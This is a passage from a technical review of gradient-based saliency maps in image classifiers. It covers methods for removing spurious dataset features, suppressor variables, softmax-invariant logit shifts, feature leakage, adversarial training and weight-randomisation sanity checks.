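|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 |
| Ordinary, leaving out photographs with patches | 0.88 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 |

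The gradient penalty did badly, but the comparison is not quite fair because memory limits restricted it to 16 images at a time and prevented a wide search for good settings. Leaving out the patched photographs worked nearly as well as the best method. A penalty also corrects only for features that someone has marked. For example, the network trained with contextual decomposition still used rulers, which appeared in roughly 13% of the malignant photographs and 5% of the benign ones.

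Correcting a model can also mean making it use a feature more. Rieger and colleagues trained networks to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the ordinary network classed 47% of black defendants and 22% of white defendants as high risk. Removing race from the inputs hardly helped, with rates of 44% and 23%, because other features such as age differ between the groups. When the penalty encouraged the network to use race together with the other features, the rates fell to 39% and 20%.

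### Corrections from a person during training

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) have a person correct the model's explanations during training. The model makes a prediction and shows a saliency map or similar explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the person marks the error, and training continues with the correction.

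The correction can be a gradient penalty or a set of counterexamples, which are copies of an image that keep its label but have random values in place of the irrelevant part. Counterexamples work with any model, even one that has no gradients. On pictures of clothing with planted decoys, a network without corrections had a test accuracy of 48%. One counterexample per image raised it to 82%, and either three counterexamples per image or the gradient penalty raised it to 85%. A program supplied perfect corrections in this test, but a tired human annotator might make mistakes.

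Schramowski and colleagues also retrained a network that had learned to recognise horses by the source tag in the corner of the image. After retraining, the saliency maps no longer highlighted the tag. This is weak evidence that the bias was corrected, because the training had directly penalised the kind of gradient used to make these maps. Test accuracy on the five classes fell from 78% to 73%, as one might expect if the network had stopped using a helpful clue.

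A test on sugar beet leaves was more convincing. Networks trained to detect a leaf disease from images that record many wavelengths of light had learned to use the nutrient gel beneath the leaves. A version of the gradient penalty, applied at the last convolutional layer, reduced accuracy on the original images from 99% to 95%. When the researchers replaced the background with the average colour of the whole image, accuracy was 82% with the penalty and 50%, or chance, without it. Replacing the background directly tests whether the networks rely on it, without depending on a saliency map.

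### Better maps without better predictions

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, asked whether a model generalises because its saliency has moved to the right place. They built two sets of chest radiographs, each with a planted correlation. In the first, 90% of the training patients with an enlarged heart came from one source and 10% from another, and the test images reversed these proportions. In the second, pneumonia was correlated with the direction of the X-ray beam in the same way.

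The comparison covers several methods of steering a network towards a marked region. Outside the region, GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two logits. ActDiff trains the network so that its internal representation of an image resembles that of a copy with the pixels outside the region shuffled. The table gives the AUC on test images and the overlap (IoU) between the input gradient's brightest pixels and the marked region.

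| Training | Source: AUC | Source: overlap | Beam: AUC | Beam: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Only images with shuffled surroundings | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

In the beam experiment, GradMask had the best-placed saliency but performed at chance. ActDiff had the best predictions, although its maps overlapped the marked region less than the ordinary network's did. In the source experiment, the network that saw only images with shuffled surroundings had the highest AUC, but its maps did not improve. ActDiff also reduced performance when there was no bias to correct. On the source data without the planted correlation, its AUC was 0.63, compared with 0.93 for ordinary training.

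These results show that a better map is not proof of a better model, although better overlap did go with better predictions on artificial images in which the spurious feature was a separate box. Overlap measures agreement with a marked region, and a hospital's image processing changes the pixels inside the lungs too. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't remove a spurious feature inside the region, and that they tested small datasets with large shifts. The original penalty may also have failed because a network can reduce it just by making its probabilities less certain. GradMask's logit difference lacks the factor 1 − 2p that makes this possible.

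### A constraint only at the training images

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, make a more general objection. The penalty flattens the model's output at the training images, but it doesn't control what happens between them. Suppose the classifier's logit were

z = 2x₁ + 4(3x₂² − 2x₂³) − 3

The logit's slope with respect to the tag is 24x₂(1 − x₂), which is zero at x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1. Every real image has one of those two values, so the gradient penalty is zero. But adding a tag raises the logit by 4, as it did in the original classifier.

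Heo and colleagues study a regression model with two features, one of them spurious. They prove that even if the slope for the spurious feature is zero at every training point, the output can still change when that feature changes, unless the model is very smooth. Strong weight decay can make a network smooth, but it smooths the network's response to every feature, including the ones that matter.

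Their alternative is to change the marked features during training and require the correct label each time. One version searches for the change that raises the loss most. It would detect that the curved logit above depends on x₂, because moving x₂ from 0 to 1 alters the prediction. But the search becomes difficult when there are many irrelevant features. If the changes are random instead, a linear example with D spurious features and one noisy relevant feature gives the relevant feature a weight of K/(K + D), where 1/K is the noise variance. With K = 10, that weight is 0.5 for 10 spurious features and 0.01 for 990.

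The next table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for three datasets. The digit task is harder than Decoy MNIST because the decoy fills half of the image. The leaf and skin lesion tasks come from earlier research.

| Training | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 10.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
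| Worst-case changes | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Worst-case changes and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

Although the gradient penalty is local, it beat ordinary training on all three datasets. Combining it with changes to the image gave the best or nearly the best result each time. The two methods compensated for each other's weaknesses. On the digits, the penalty reduced the median gradient on the decoy to 0.0023, but it also shrank the gradient on the digit itself, and the ratio of decoy to digit gradient was still 0.26. Training against changes to the decoy, in a version that limits their largest possible effect, left much larger gradients on the decoy (6.7) but a ratio of only 0.05.

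The gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign skin lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancerous lesions fell from 79.6% to 63.2%, a drop that the averages don't show. In a clinic, missing more cancers could easily outweigh the improvement on benign lesions.

### Newer penalties and alternatives

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, answer the objection by penalising the largest gradient in a whole region around each image. If m marks the irrelevant features and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, the penalty is

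λ · max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇ₓf(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

The slope of the curved logit is zero at x₂ = 0, but 2.16 at x₂ = 0.1 and 6 at x₂ = 0.5. A search that reaches the points with nonzero slope will detect the reliance. If the gradient stays below δ throughout the region, moving the marked features a distance r within that region changes the output by at most δr.

Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a deep network, so Ghitu and colleagues try random sampling, a gradient-based search and a calculated upper bound. They report about 20% fewer misclassifications than the best earlier methods, and found that marking a fifth of the training examples could be enough. Wicker and Piratla, who helped with this repair of the method, had also worked on the 2023 objection to it.

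Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, are more sceptical of adding any penalty, because the cross-entropy and the penalty may push the parameters in opposite directions and leave training stuck. In the linear tag classifier, this opposition is harmless because it keeps the tag's weight near zero. In a deep network, it may also interfere with learning the right features.

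The method alternates between two steps. It first trains the whole network on the labels, then adjusts one added layer so that the network's internal features for the full image resemble those for a copy showing only the relevant region. The user marks the relevant region, such as the beak that distinguishes two bird species, instead of listing everything the network should ignore.

In one test, networks learned from 100 drawings whether a triangle pointed up or down, then judged pentagons cut from triangles. Accuracy was 67.3% with ordinary training, 60.5% with the gradient penalty and 85.5% with the two-step method. The advantage disappeared in another task with 1,000 drawings, 90% of them from one class. These experiments mainly show that marks help when data are scarce, which is a different problem from removing a strong dataset bias.

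*Explainability-Guided Defense* (Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, 2026) uses automatic rules instead of a person to choose which gradients to penalise. It penalises the gradient on a feature if the feature's LIME score is high but unsupported by a reference network, if the gradient is large, or if the feature's scores are unstable. The method is meant to protect image classifiers against tiny malicious changes to the input. It would have a weakness as a way of removing dataset bias, because a reference network trained on similar data might rely on the same token as the biased model.

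### Editing one layer

Retraining is expensive, and a developer may want to remove a single bad association from a finished network. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, do this by editing one layer. They treat the layer as a table that associates each incoming pattern, or key k, with an output v = Wk. The edit changes the output for one key, k\*, while disturbing the other associations as little as possible:

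W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Here C summarises the keys that the layer already handles, and the software solves for the vector Λ. In a small version of the tag example, W is (2, 4), the key for the bone finding is (1, 0) and the key for the tag is (0, 1). C is then the identity matrix. Setting the tag's output to zero requires a Λ of −4, which changes the weights to (2, 0). The tag no longer affects the output, and the finding's weight is unchanged.

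In a real network, k\* comes from an image that contains the spurious feature, and the desired output comes from a cleaned copy. Input gradients help choose which layer to edit. Yang and colleagues compute integrated gradients from the image with the spurious feature to the cleaned copy, scoring the values at each layer instead of the pixels. By completeness, the scores at every layer add up to the same difference in output between the two images, so the layers can be compared. The software then estimates how much an edit at each layer would reduce this difference and picks the most promising layer. Earlier methods usually edited the last convolutional layer by default, although the best choice varies.

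The method can work with a single cleaned image and has been tested on backdoors, spurious correlations and skin lesions. The integrated gradients only determine where to edit the model, so someone must already have recognised the spurious feature and removed it from an image. The argument that the edit will spare other associations also assumes that the network was trained on images both with and without the feature.

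### Repair without saliency

If the spurious feature is known, removing it from the data may be simplest, as Tao and Shokri recommend. Rieger and colleagues' skin-lesion results support this, since leaving out the patched photographs gave an AUC only 0.01 lower than the contextual decomposition penalty. But Ross and colleagues argue that people mark irrelevant regions imprecisely, and that a penalty discourages a model from using those regions without deleting information that may be useful.

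Rebalancing changes how often the network sees each image without changing the images themselves. Kumar's method, described earlier, uses a blur as the disturbance. He splits each class by whether the blur flipped the prediction, then retrains with all the resulting groups appearing equally often. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8% without group labels or marked pixels. Using the true groups raised it to 85.8%, so Kumar's method achieved about four-fifths of that gain.

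The method worked even though only 169 of the 462 images whose predictions flipped showed a bird on the wrong background. Favouring a few hundred ordinary images did little damage, and accuracy on the two common groups fell by less than two points. But the evidence comes from one dataset and one training run, and a blur that exposes reliance on backgrounds may not work for other biases.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) instead select a small part of the data for training. They first train a network that concentrates on the easiest images, so that it learns mainly the spurious feature. A second network learns what the first one missed. The two networks' losses provide separate difficulty scores for the spurious and relevant features, which the method uses to choose images. Ordinary training on a tenth of Waterbirds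 chosen this way improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33%.

This approach assumes that networks learn the spurious feature first. In a simplified model, Fazla and Hashemi prove that this happens if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and relevant features and α is the share of images that fit the spurious correlation. If 95% of images fit, the condition requires the spurious feature to be more than 1.11 times as strong as the relevant one. If 60% fit, it must be more than five times as strong, so the method could miss a weak bias.

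The approaches differ most in what someone must know before starting.

| Approach | Needed in advance |
|---|---|
| Gradient penalty (Ross and colleagues) | Irrelevant features, marked in some of the images |
| Contextual decomposition (Rieger and colleagues) | Irrelevant features, or a rule such as "single pixels should not matter" |
| Counterexamples (Schramowski and colleagues) | Irrelevant features and suitable replacements for them |
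| Training against changes (Heo and colleagues) | Irrelevant features and how far they can vary |
| Two-step training (Tao and Shokri) | Relevant features |
| Layer editing (Yang and colleagues) | At least one image with the spurious feature and a cleaned copy |
| Rebalancing with true groups | The spurious attribute of every training image |
| Rebalancing by blurring (Kumar) | Class labels, and exceptions that are fragile under blur |
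| Selecting data (Fazla and Hashemi) | Class labels, and a spurious feature that the network learns first |

Suppressing concepts found by gradient probes also works without labels for the bias, but a person has to interpret the concepts to know what the repair removed.

Rebalancing requires data that include exceptions to the correlation. If every radiograph with pneumonia has a token and no other radiograph does, there are no exceptions to show the network more often. A penalty can still discourage the network from using the token, and Heo and colleagues give medical imaging as a field where data without exceptions are likely. Rebalancing has the advantage for a bias in colour or sharpness, because nobody can mark the bias's location, as a penalty requires, but the dataset may well contain exceptions.

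## Why can a large gradient fall on a feature that does not matter?

A gradient penalty only makes sense if a large gradient marks something the model should not use. Saturation can hide a feature that decides a prediction, but a feature that does not matter can also have a large gradient. If the feature has no association with the label, the gradient may describe the model correctly while the reader infers too much from it. The reader may also have differentiated the wrong output, as when a feature's effect on the scores cancels out in the probabilities.

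### Units

Suppose a classifier uses the diameter of a skin lesion, and its logit rises by 50 for each extra metre. That is the same as 0.5 per centimetre or 0.05 per millimetre:

∂f/∂x_cm = (1/100) · ∂f/∂x_m

All three derivatives are correct, and the predictions don't depend on which unit the clinic records. The error comes from comparing them with the derivative for another feature, such as 0.02 per year of age. Diameter looks 2,500 times as important as age when measured in metres, but only 2.5 times as important when measured in millimetres.

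A common remedy is to multiply each derivative by the feature's standard deviation. If diameters have a standard deviation of 2 millimetres and ages have one of 15 years, the scaled values are 0.1 for diameter and 0.3 for age, whatever the units. But the scaled values depend on the dataset. A hospital tag that appears in 1% of images has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so scaling reduces its gradient from 4 to 0.4, although the tag may determine the diagnosis in every image that contains it.

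This problem mostly doesn't affect saliency maps because all pixels share a unit. Recording brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides every entry in the gradient by 255, which leaves the map's pattern unchanged.

### Correlated features

Let x₂ stand for a hospital's token and x₃ for its style of image processing, and suppose that every training image has both or neither. The logit is

z = 2x₁ + a·x₂ + b·x₃ − 3

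Any a and b that add up to 4, such as (4, 0), (2, 2) or (100, −96), give the same prediction for every training image. In the last case, the two features have large gradients, but together they add only 4 to the logit.

The split depends partly on the random starting weights. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the average of (p − y) times its feature. Since x₂ equals x₃ in every image, both weights change by the same amount, and the difference a − b keeps its starting value. Weight decay favours an equal split, because 2² + 2² is less than 4² + 0².

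The saliency vector is correct for each of these models, but they would give different outputs for an image with the token and another hospital's processing. The training data contain no such image, so how the gradient is split between the two features reveals nothing about the dataset. Changing both features together is more informative, because it moves the logit by 4 in every version. Schwenke and Atzmueller similarly distinguish the smallest set of inputs that determines the class from the set of all inputs with relevant information. A map that highlights only the token could include every input needed to determine the class but miss others with relevant information.

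Neighbouring pixels, for example, usually have almost the same brightness. A network can therefore give two neighbours large gradients of opposite sign with little effect on its output for real photographs, which may explain some of the speckle in saliency maps.

### Features that cancel noise

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example in which a feature has a large gradient but no association with the label. One sensor on a person's head records the brain signal s that researchers want to detect, plus interference d from the heartbeat, so x₁ = s + d. A second sensor records only the heartbeat, so x₂ = d. The best predictor of the signal is

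x₁ − x₂ = s

The model's gradient is (1, −1), so the two sensors look equally important, although the second, x₂, contains none of the signal. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, meaning that it is independent of the target but improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature.

A suppressor can even have the larger weight. In a second example, the average of x₁ is 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while the average of x₂ is zero in both. The noise in the two features has variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. Adding k times x₂ to x₁ leaves the distance between the classes unchanged, but the variance of the noise becomes

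1.02 − 0.60k + 0.15k²

This is lowest, at 0.42, when k = 2. The best classifier therefore gives the uninformative feature twice the weight of the informative one. Its output correlates with the label at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for x₁ alone and 0.04 for x₂ alone.

Haufe and colleagues propose converting the weights of a linear model into a "pattern", the covariance of each feature with the model's output. In the heartbeat example, the covariance of x₂ with x₁ − x₂ is the covariance of d with s, which is zero. The covariance for x₁ is the variance of s, so the pattern picks out only the first sensor. The weights can replace the pattern only if the features are uncorrelated, which is rare in brain recordings. *Shared and unique brain network features predict cognitive, personality, and mental health* applies this conversion to connections between brain regions, where head motion can be a source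 of noise like the heartbeat.

### What suppressors mean for dataset bias

A radiograph could contain a suppressor too. Suppose the brightness of a patch of lung depends on both disease and X-ray exposure, while the brightness of an empty corner depends only on exposure. A good network might subtract the corner's brightness from the lung's to correct for exposure. Its saliency map would then highlight the corner, much as it would if the network relied on a hospital's token there.

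The map would correctly show that the network is sensitive to the corner, because brightening only the corner lowers the score. But a stronger exposure brightens both the corner and the lung, and the score stays the same. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that such cases cast doubt on the notion of a model "using a feature". In their clinical example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a model may need age to interpret the reading. An auditor who finds a large gradient on age could wrongly conclude that the training data linked age to the disease.

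Painting over the corner changes the predictions, so the network relies on it in that sense, but the edit does not show whether this reliance reflects dataset bias. The evidence against bias comes from the labels, because the corner's brightness is not associated with the diagnosis, whereas the token is more common in images labelled "pneumonia". An auditor who skips the comparison with the labels could mistake a useful correction for a bias, and a gradient penalty would then make the model worse.

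A suppressor can still cause a model to fail on data from elsewhere. Suppose another hospital crops its images so that the corner no longer reflects exposure, and x₂ contains unrelated noise of the same variance. Subtracting x₂ then doubles the noise variance instead of removing the noise. Rebalancing the labels wouldn't help, because label imbalance didn't cause the failure.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what many attribution methods do with one informative feature and one suppressor. If the noise in the two features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

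w₂/w₁ = −c · s₁/s₂

With c = 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the ratio is −1.01, so the suppressor's gradient is slightly larger in magnitude than the informative feature's. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients also give the suppressor a non-zero score. Tests that delete a feature and measure the loss of accuracy do too, and researchers often use these tests to judge whether an attribution method is faithful. The methods that give the suppressor a score of zero all use the statistics of the training data as well as the model.

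Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the label. This is a reasonable requirement for a claim about a dataset, but it is not a description of the model, and it runs into difficulty when features interact. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, consider three features built from two signals and a distractor:

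x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The label is the sign of s₁s₂, which a model can compute exactly as (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). The gradient of that product is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). For s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1, it is (−1, 2, 3), so the distractor x₃ has the largest gradient.

PatternLocal addresses this problem by first approximating the model with a linear function near the input. It then measures how each feature varies with that function's output across similar training examples. In this case, the distractor's score is exactly zero. On synthetic images with known answers, PatternLocal gave fewer false positives than the other methods tested, but it needs the training data and enough examples close to the input.

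In the same example, none of the three features is associated with the label by itself. Whatever the value of x₁, x₂ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the label is too. Checking each feature separately against the labels would therefore make x₁ and x₂ look as irrelevant as the distractor. In a biased dataset, a simple count can similarly miss a tag that predicts the diagnosis only in combination with something else, such as the type of scanner.

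*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) acknowledges that it is hard to estimate how often suppressors mislead people in practice. *Feature salience* looked for their effect using watermarks on photographs of cats and dogs. The watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats in one training set, on half of each in a second, and on none in a third. In the second set, the watermark carried no information about the label, but a network might still have to subtract it from the image to recognize the animal.

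Networks trained on the second set highlighted the watermark less than networks that had never seen one, whereas they should have highlighted it more if suppression explained the highlights. In a comparison of the first two sets, the watermark's link with the label explained only 2% to 3% of the variation in scores, while its presence in the test image explained 61% to 70%. The researchers tested five methods, which did not include the plain gradient. When they recoded the images so that dark pixels had high values, three of the five mostly gave watermarks less weight than before. All three multiply by pixel values, exactly or in effect, so part of the original highlighting probably came from that multiplication.

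### A shift that the softmax removes

The tag classifier used earlier has a logit of 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 3 for "abnormal" and 0 for "normal". Adding the same quantity to both logits gives other classifiers with identical probabilities:

| Added to both logits | "Abnormal" logit | "Normal" logit | Gradient of "abnormal" logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 3 | 0 | (2, 4) |
| −4x₂ | 2x₁ − 3 | −4x₂ | (2, 0) |
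| 96x₂ | 2x₁ + 100x₂ − 3 | 96x₂ | (2, 100) |

In the second row the tag has no gradient at all, although it affects the diagnosis just as much as in the first. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this works for any number of classes and any function g(x):

exp(f_c + g) / Σ_k exp(f_k + g) = e^g exp f_c / (e^g Σ_k exp f_k) = p_c

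Adding the same function g of the input to every logit f_c leaves every probability unchanged, because the factor e^g cancels in the softmax. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇f_c to ∇f_c + ∇g. Since g can be any function, a suitable choice could produce any pattern on the saliency map.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, modified a standard photograph classifier. They summed the values in the top left cell of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by ten and added the result to every logit. The Grad-CAM maps computed from logits then highlighted the top left corner, whether the class was "soccer ball" or "maze". The maps computed from probabilities did not change.

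Lerma and Lucas think such a shift might also arise by accident, since the loss is the same with or without it. But ordinary training makes an extreme case unlikely. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to logit k is p_k − y_k, and these derivatives sum to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the average of the last layer's weight vectors. This average stays at its small random starting value, or shrinks if weight decay is used.

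In this argument the gradient describes the logit accurately, but the logit is not the prediction. Differentiating the loss for class c, which is −log p_c, removes the shift:

∇ℓ_c = −∇f_c + Σ_k p_k ∇f_k

Adding g to every logit adds −∇g to the first term and, because the probabilities sum to one, +∇g to the second. These cancel, as do the contributions of g to the gradient of a probability or of the difference between two logits.

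Using the gradient of the loss or the probability only partly solves the problem. These gradients nearly vanish when the network is confident, so small irregularities left by training can dominate the map. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that adding a small, rapid oscillation to the loss, like the sine term in the earlier tag example, can greatly change the loss's slope while barely changing its value.

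### Gradients as a picture of the data

If the logits' gradients could be anything, it is puzzling that they often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier contains an implicit model of what its images look like. Suppose the joint probability density of an image x and a class c is proportional to exp f_c(x). Bayes' rule then gives exactly the softmax for the probability of the class given the image. If the classes are equally common,

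∇f_c(x) = ∇ log p(x | c)

On this reading, the gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of its class. Adding g to every logit makes some images more plausible overall without changing any image's class. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that gradients look meaningful when this implicit density resembles the real distribution of images.

They tested it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by changing how well the implicit density fitted the data. One network had an added training term based on score matching, which minimises the average squared distance between ∇ log p of the model and ∇ log p of the data. The true density is unknown, but integration by parts turns this average into a constant plus the average of

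trace(∇² log p) + ½‖∇ log p‖²

where p is now the model's density alone. A second network had a term designed to make the fit worse, and a third had a plain penalty on the size of its gradients. To check the fit, the researchers changed random images step by step to raise the logit of a chosen class, then asked a separate classifier to recognise the results.

| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images recognised |
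|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Reversed score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The researchers then replaced the pixels that had the smallest gradients with the image's average colour and measured how much accuracy remained. The score-matched and gradient-penalised networks did best and the reversed one worst, as expected under the hypothesis. But both successful penalties also make a network smoother, which might improve its gradients regardless of any density. The plain gradient penalty also produced more recognisable images than score matching did, and Srinivas and Fleuret do not explain why.

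In a further test, the researchers used each network's gradients to choose which pixels to remove from the images given to the ordinary network. The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks identified unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did, which is a stronger reason to doubt that a map describes one particular network. If gradients partly reflect what is typical of a class, a source tag could stand out because it is common in photographs of horses, even if the network hardly uses it to recognise them. Such a map would be useful for finding patterns in the dataset but would be poor evidence that the network relies on them.

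### Leakage from other images

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the useful information was. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same pattern of lines in every image, so it carries no information about the class.

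Networks trained on these images were right 99.99% of the time. Blanking out the block of lines almost never changed a prediction, but the gradients highlighted that block as well as the digit. In new networks trained on images with the digit always on top, the gradients highlighted only the top block. The researchers call this effect feature leakage, meaning that the map for one image also shows where useful features appear in other images.

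In a simplified version, each input has ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is 1 or −1 and gives the label, and the other nine are zero. The sum of the first five numbers classifies every input correctly, and its gradient is 1 for all five, whichever one gives the label. A network with a hidden layer could learn a function whose gradient singles out the number that gives the label. But Shah and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer has a classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes whose gradient is equally large at all five positions and zero at the rest. Real networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

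The gradient correctly measures how sensitive these networks are to changes in the input. A digit drawn over the lines would change the score, just as certain added strokes would turn the earlier "2" into an "8". This sensitivity does not show that the lines already in the block influenced the prediction. If hospitals put their tokens in different corners, a map might highlight a rib in one corner because tokens often appear there in other radiographs. Such a map could even give an auditor a clue that the dataset contains a token absent from this image. The clue is unreliable, however, since few maps in Google PAIR's watermark demonstration highlighted an empty corner.

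### The retraining comparison

Real photographs come with no list of useful pixels, so Shah and colleagues tested the gradients by retraining. They ranked the pixels of each image by the size of their gradients and made two new datasets. One kept only the top k% of pixels in each image and the other only the bottom k%, with everything else set to zero. They trained a new network on each and subtracted the accuracies:

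DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k% − accuracy with the bottom k%

A positive value means that the pixels with large gradients contain more usable information about the label. A random ranking would average zero.

For fully connected networks, the result was positive on photographs of house numbers and about as good as random on small pictures of clothing. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever k was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative than those with the largest.

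This is strong evidence against using gradient size to rank pixels by usefulness, but weaker evidence about what the original networks relied on. The comparison assumes that a retrained network learns the same features as the original, and Shah and colleagues concede that they can't establish this on real data. The shape of the blanked area may also reveal the class, a problem that Schwenke and Atzmueller raise about masking in general. If every pixel carries the same information, the difference is zero no matter how good the ranking is.

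### Why robust networks have cleaner gradients

The results were much better for adversarially trained networks, which learn to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to their input. At each training step, the software searches for the change δ, up to a size ε, that raises the loss most, and trains the network on the altered image. On BlockMNIST, the gradients of these networks highlighted the digit and not the lines. In the retraining comparison, their values were positive on the real datasets too, and rose as ε increased.

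Part of the explanation follows from a linear approximation. For small changes measured by their Euclidean length,

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖

Adversarial training therefore acts roughly like a penalty on the whole input gradient, and the network keeps only the sensitivity that it needs.

The ten-number example shows how adversarial training can stop leakage. Shah and colleagues let the adversary change every number by up to 0.35. If the network simply sums the numbers, five such changes add up to 1.75, enough to outweigh a signal of 1. A network can resist by ignoring any number between −0.5 and 0.5, because the empty positions stay within 0.35 of zero while the signal stays at 0.65 or more. The slope is then zero at the empty positions, so the gradient marks only the signal, as the researchers saw in networks trained this way.

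There are several broader explanations, none of them settled. Shah and colleagues review proposals that adversarial training suppresses irrelevant features, makes explanations sparser and more stable, or turns the gradient towards directions in which real images vary. They criticise one experiment supporting the last proposal because it used two-dimensional data and its result does not hold in higher dimensions, though they consider their own findings consistent with the proposal. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture, without testing it, that score matching may have similar effects to adversarial training because both often limit the gradient's size.

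Adversarial training makes gradients cleaner but has drawbacks for an audit. It produces a different network, usually with lower accuracy on ordinary images, so its saliency maps do not show what the original network had learned. It also doesn't remove dataset bias by itself, because the changes it makes to images may easily be too small to erase a bright metal token. And the flat response that prevents leakage would leave the map dark in a corner with no token, even if the network relies on the token whenever one is there.

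## Does a saliency map reflect what the model has learned?

Saliency maps often look convincing because they outline the object in the photograph. An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, does the same without a classifier or any training data. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some saliency maps look strikingly similar to an edge detector's output. A person who expects a classifier to use the bird in a photograph will readily accept an outline of the bird as an explanation. An outline of the lungs could reassure an auditor in the same way, even if an untrained network would have produced it too.

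A saliency map can mark an edge even when the network is untrained, as a very small example shows. Suppose a row of pixels has a brightness of 0.2 on the left and 0.9 on the right. At each position, an untrained filter computes twice the pixel's brightness minus the brightness of the next pixel to the right. The network applies a ReLU to each result and outputs the sum. The filter's result is positive everywhere except at the boundary, where it is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 and the ReLU outputs zero. Away from the ends of the row, the gradient is 2 − 1 = 1 at every pixel except the last dark one, where it is −1, and the first bright one, where it is 2, so the boundary shows up in the map.

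Adebayo and colleagues derive the same result for two-dimensional images. The gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are on, and that pattern is the same throughout a uniform region but changes at an edge. They suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a saliency map depends on what a network has learned by replacing the trained weights with random numbers and drawing the map again. They randomised the last layer, then also the layer before it, and so on down to the first. After each step, they compared the new map with the original map of the same image. In a second version, they randomised only one layer at a time and left the others as trained. The networks classified ImageNet photographs, handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing.

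They compared the maps using four measures. The first two were Spearman correlations, which measure how closely two maps agree when their pixels are ranked by score. One used the signed scores and the other used their absolute values. The third was SSIM, the similarity index used in the planted-bias experiments, and the fourth compared the directions of the edges in each small area. When they compared plain-gradient maps with random noise, all four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

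"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also describes a separate test, in which new networks were trained on images with shuffled labels until they classified more than 95% of the training set correctly. The networks could only do this by memorising the images, and they did no better than chance on new ones. This matters for dataset bias because shuffling the labels breaks any link between a hospital's tag and a diagnosis. If a method produces the same maps for these networks as for networks trained on the true labels, it can't reveal such a link.

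| Method | After randomising the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changed | Map changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changed | Map changed and became more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still highlighted |

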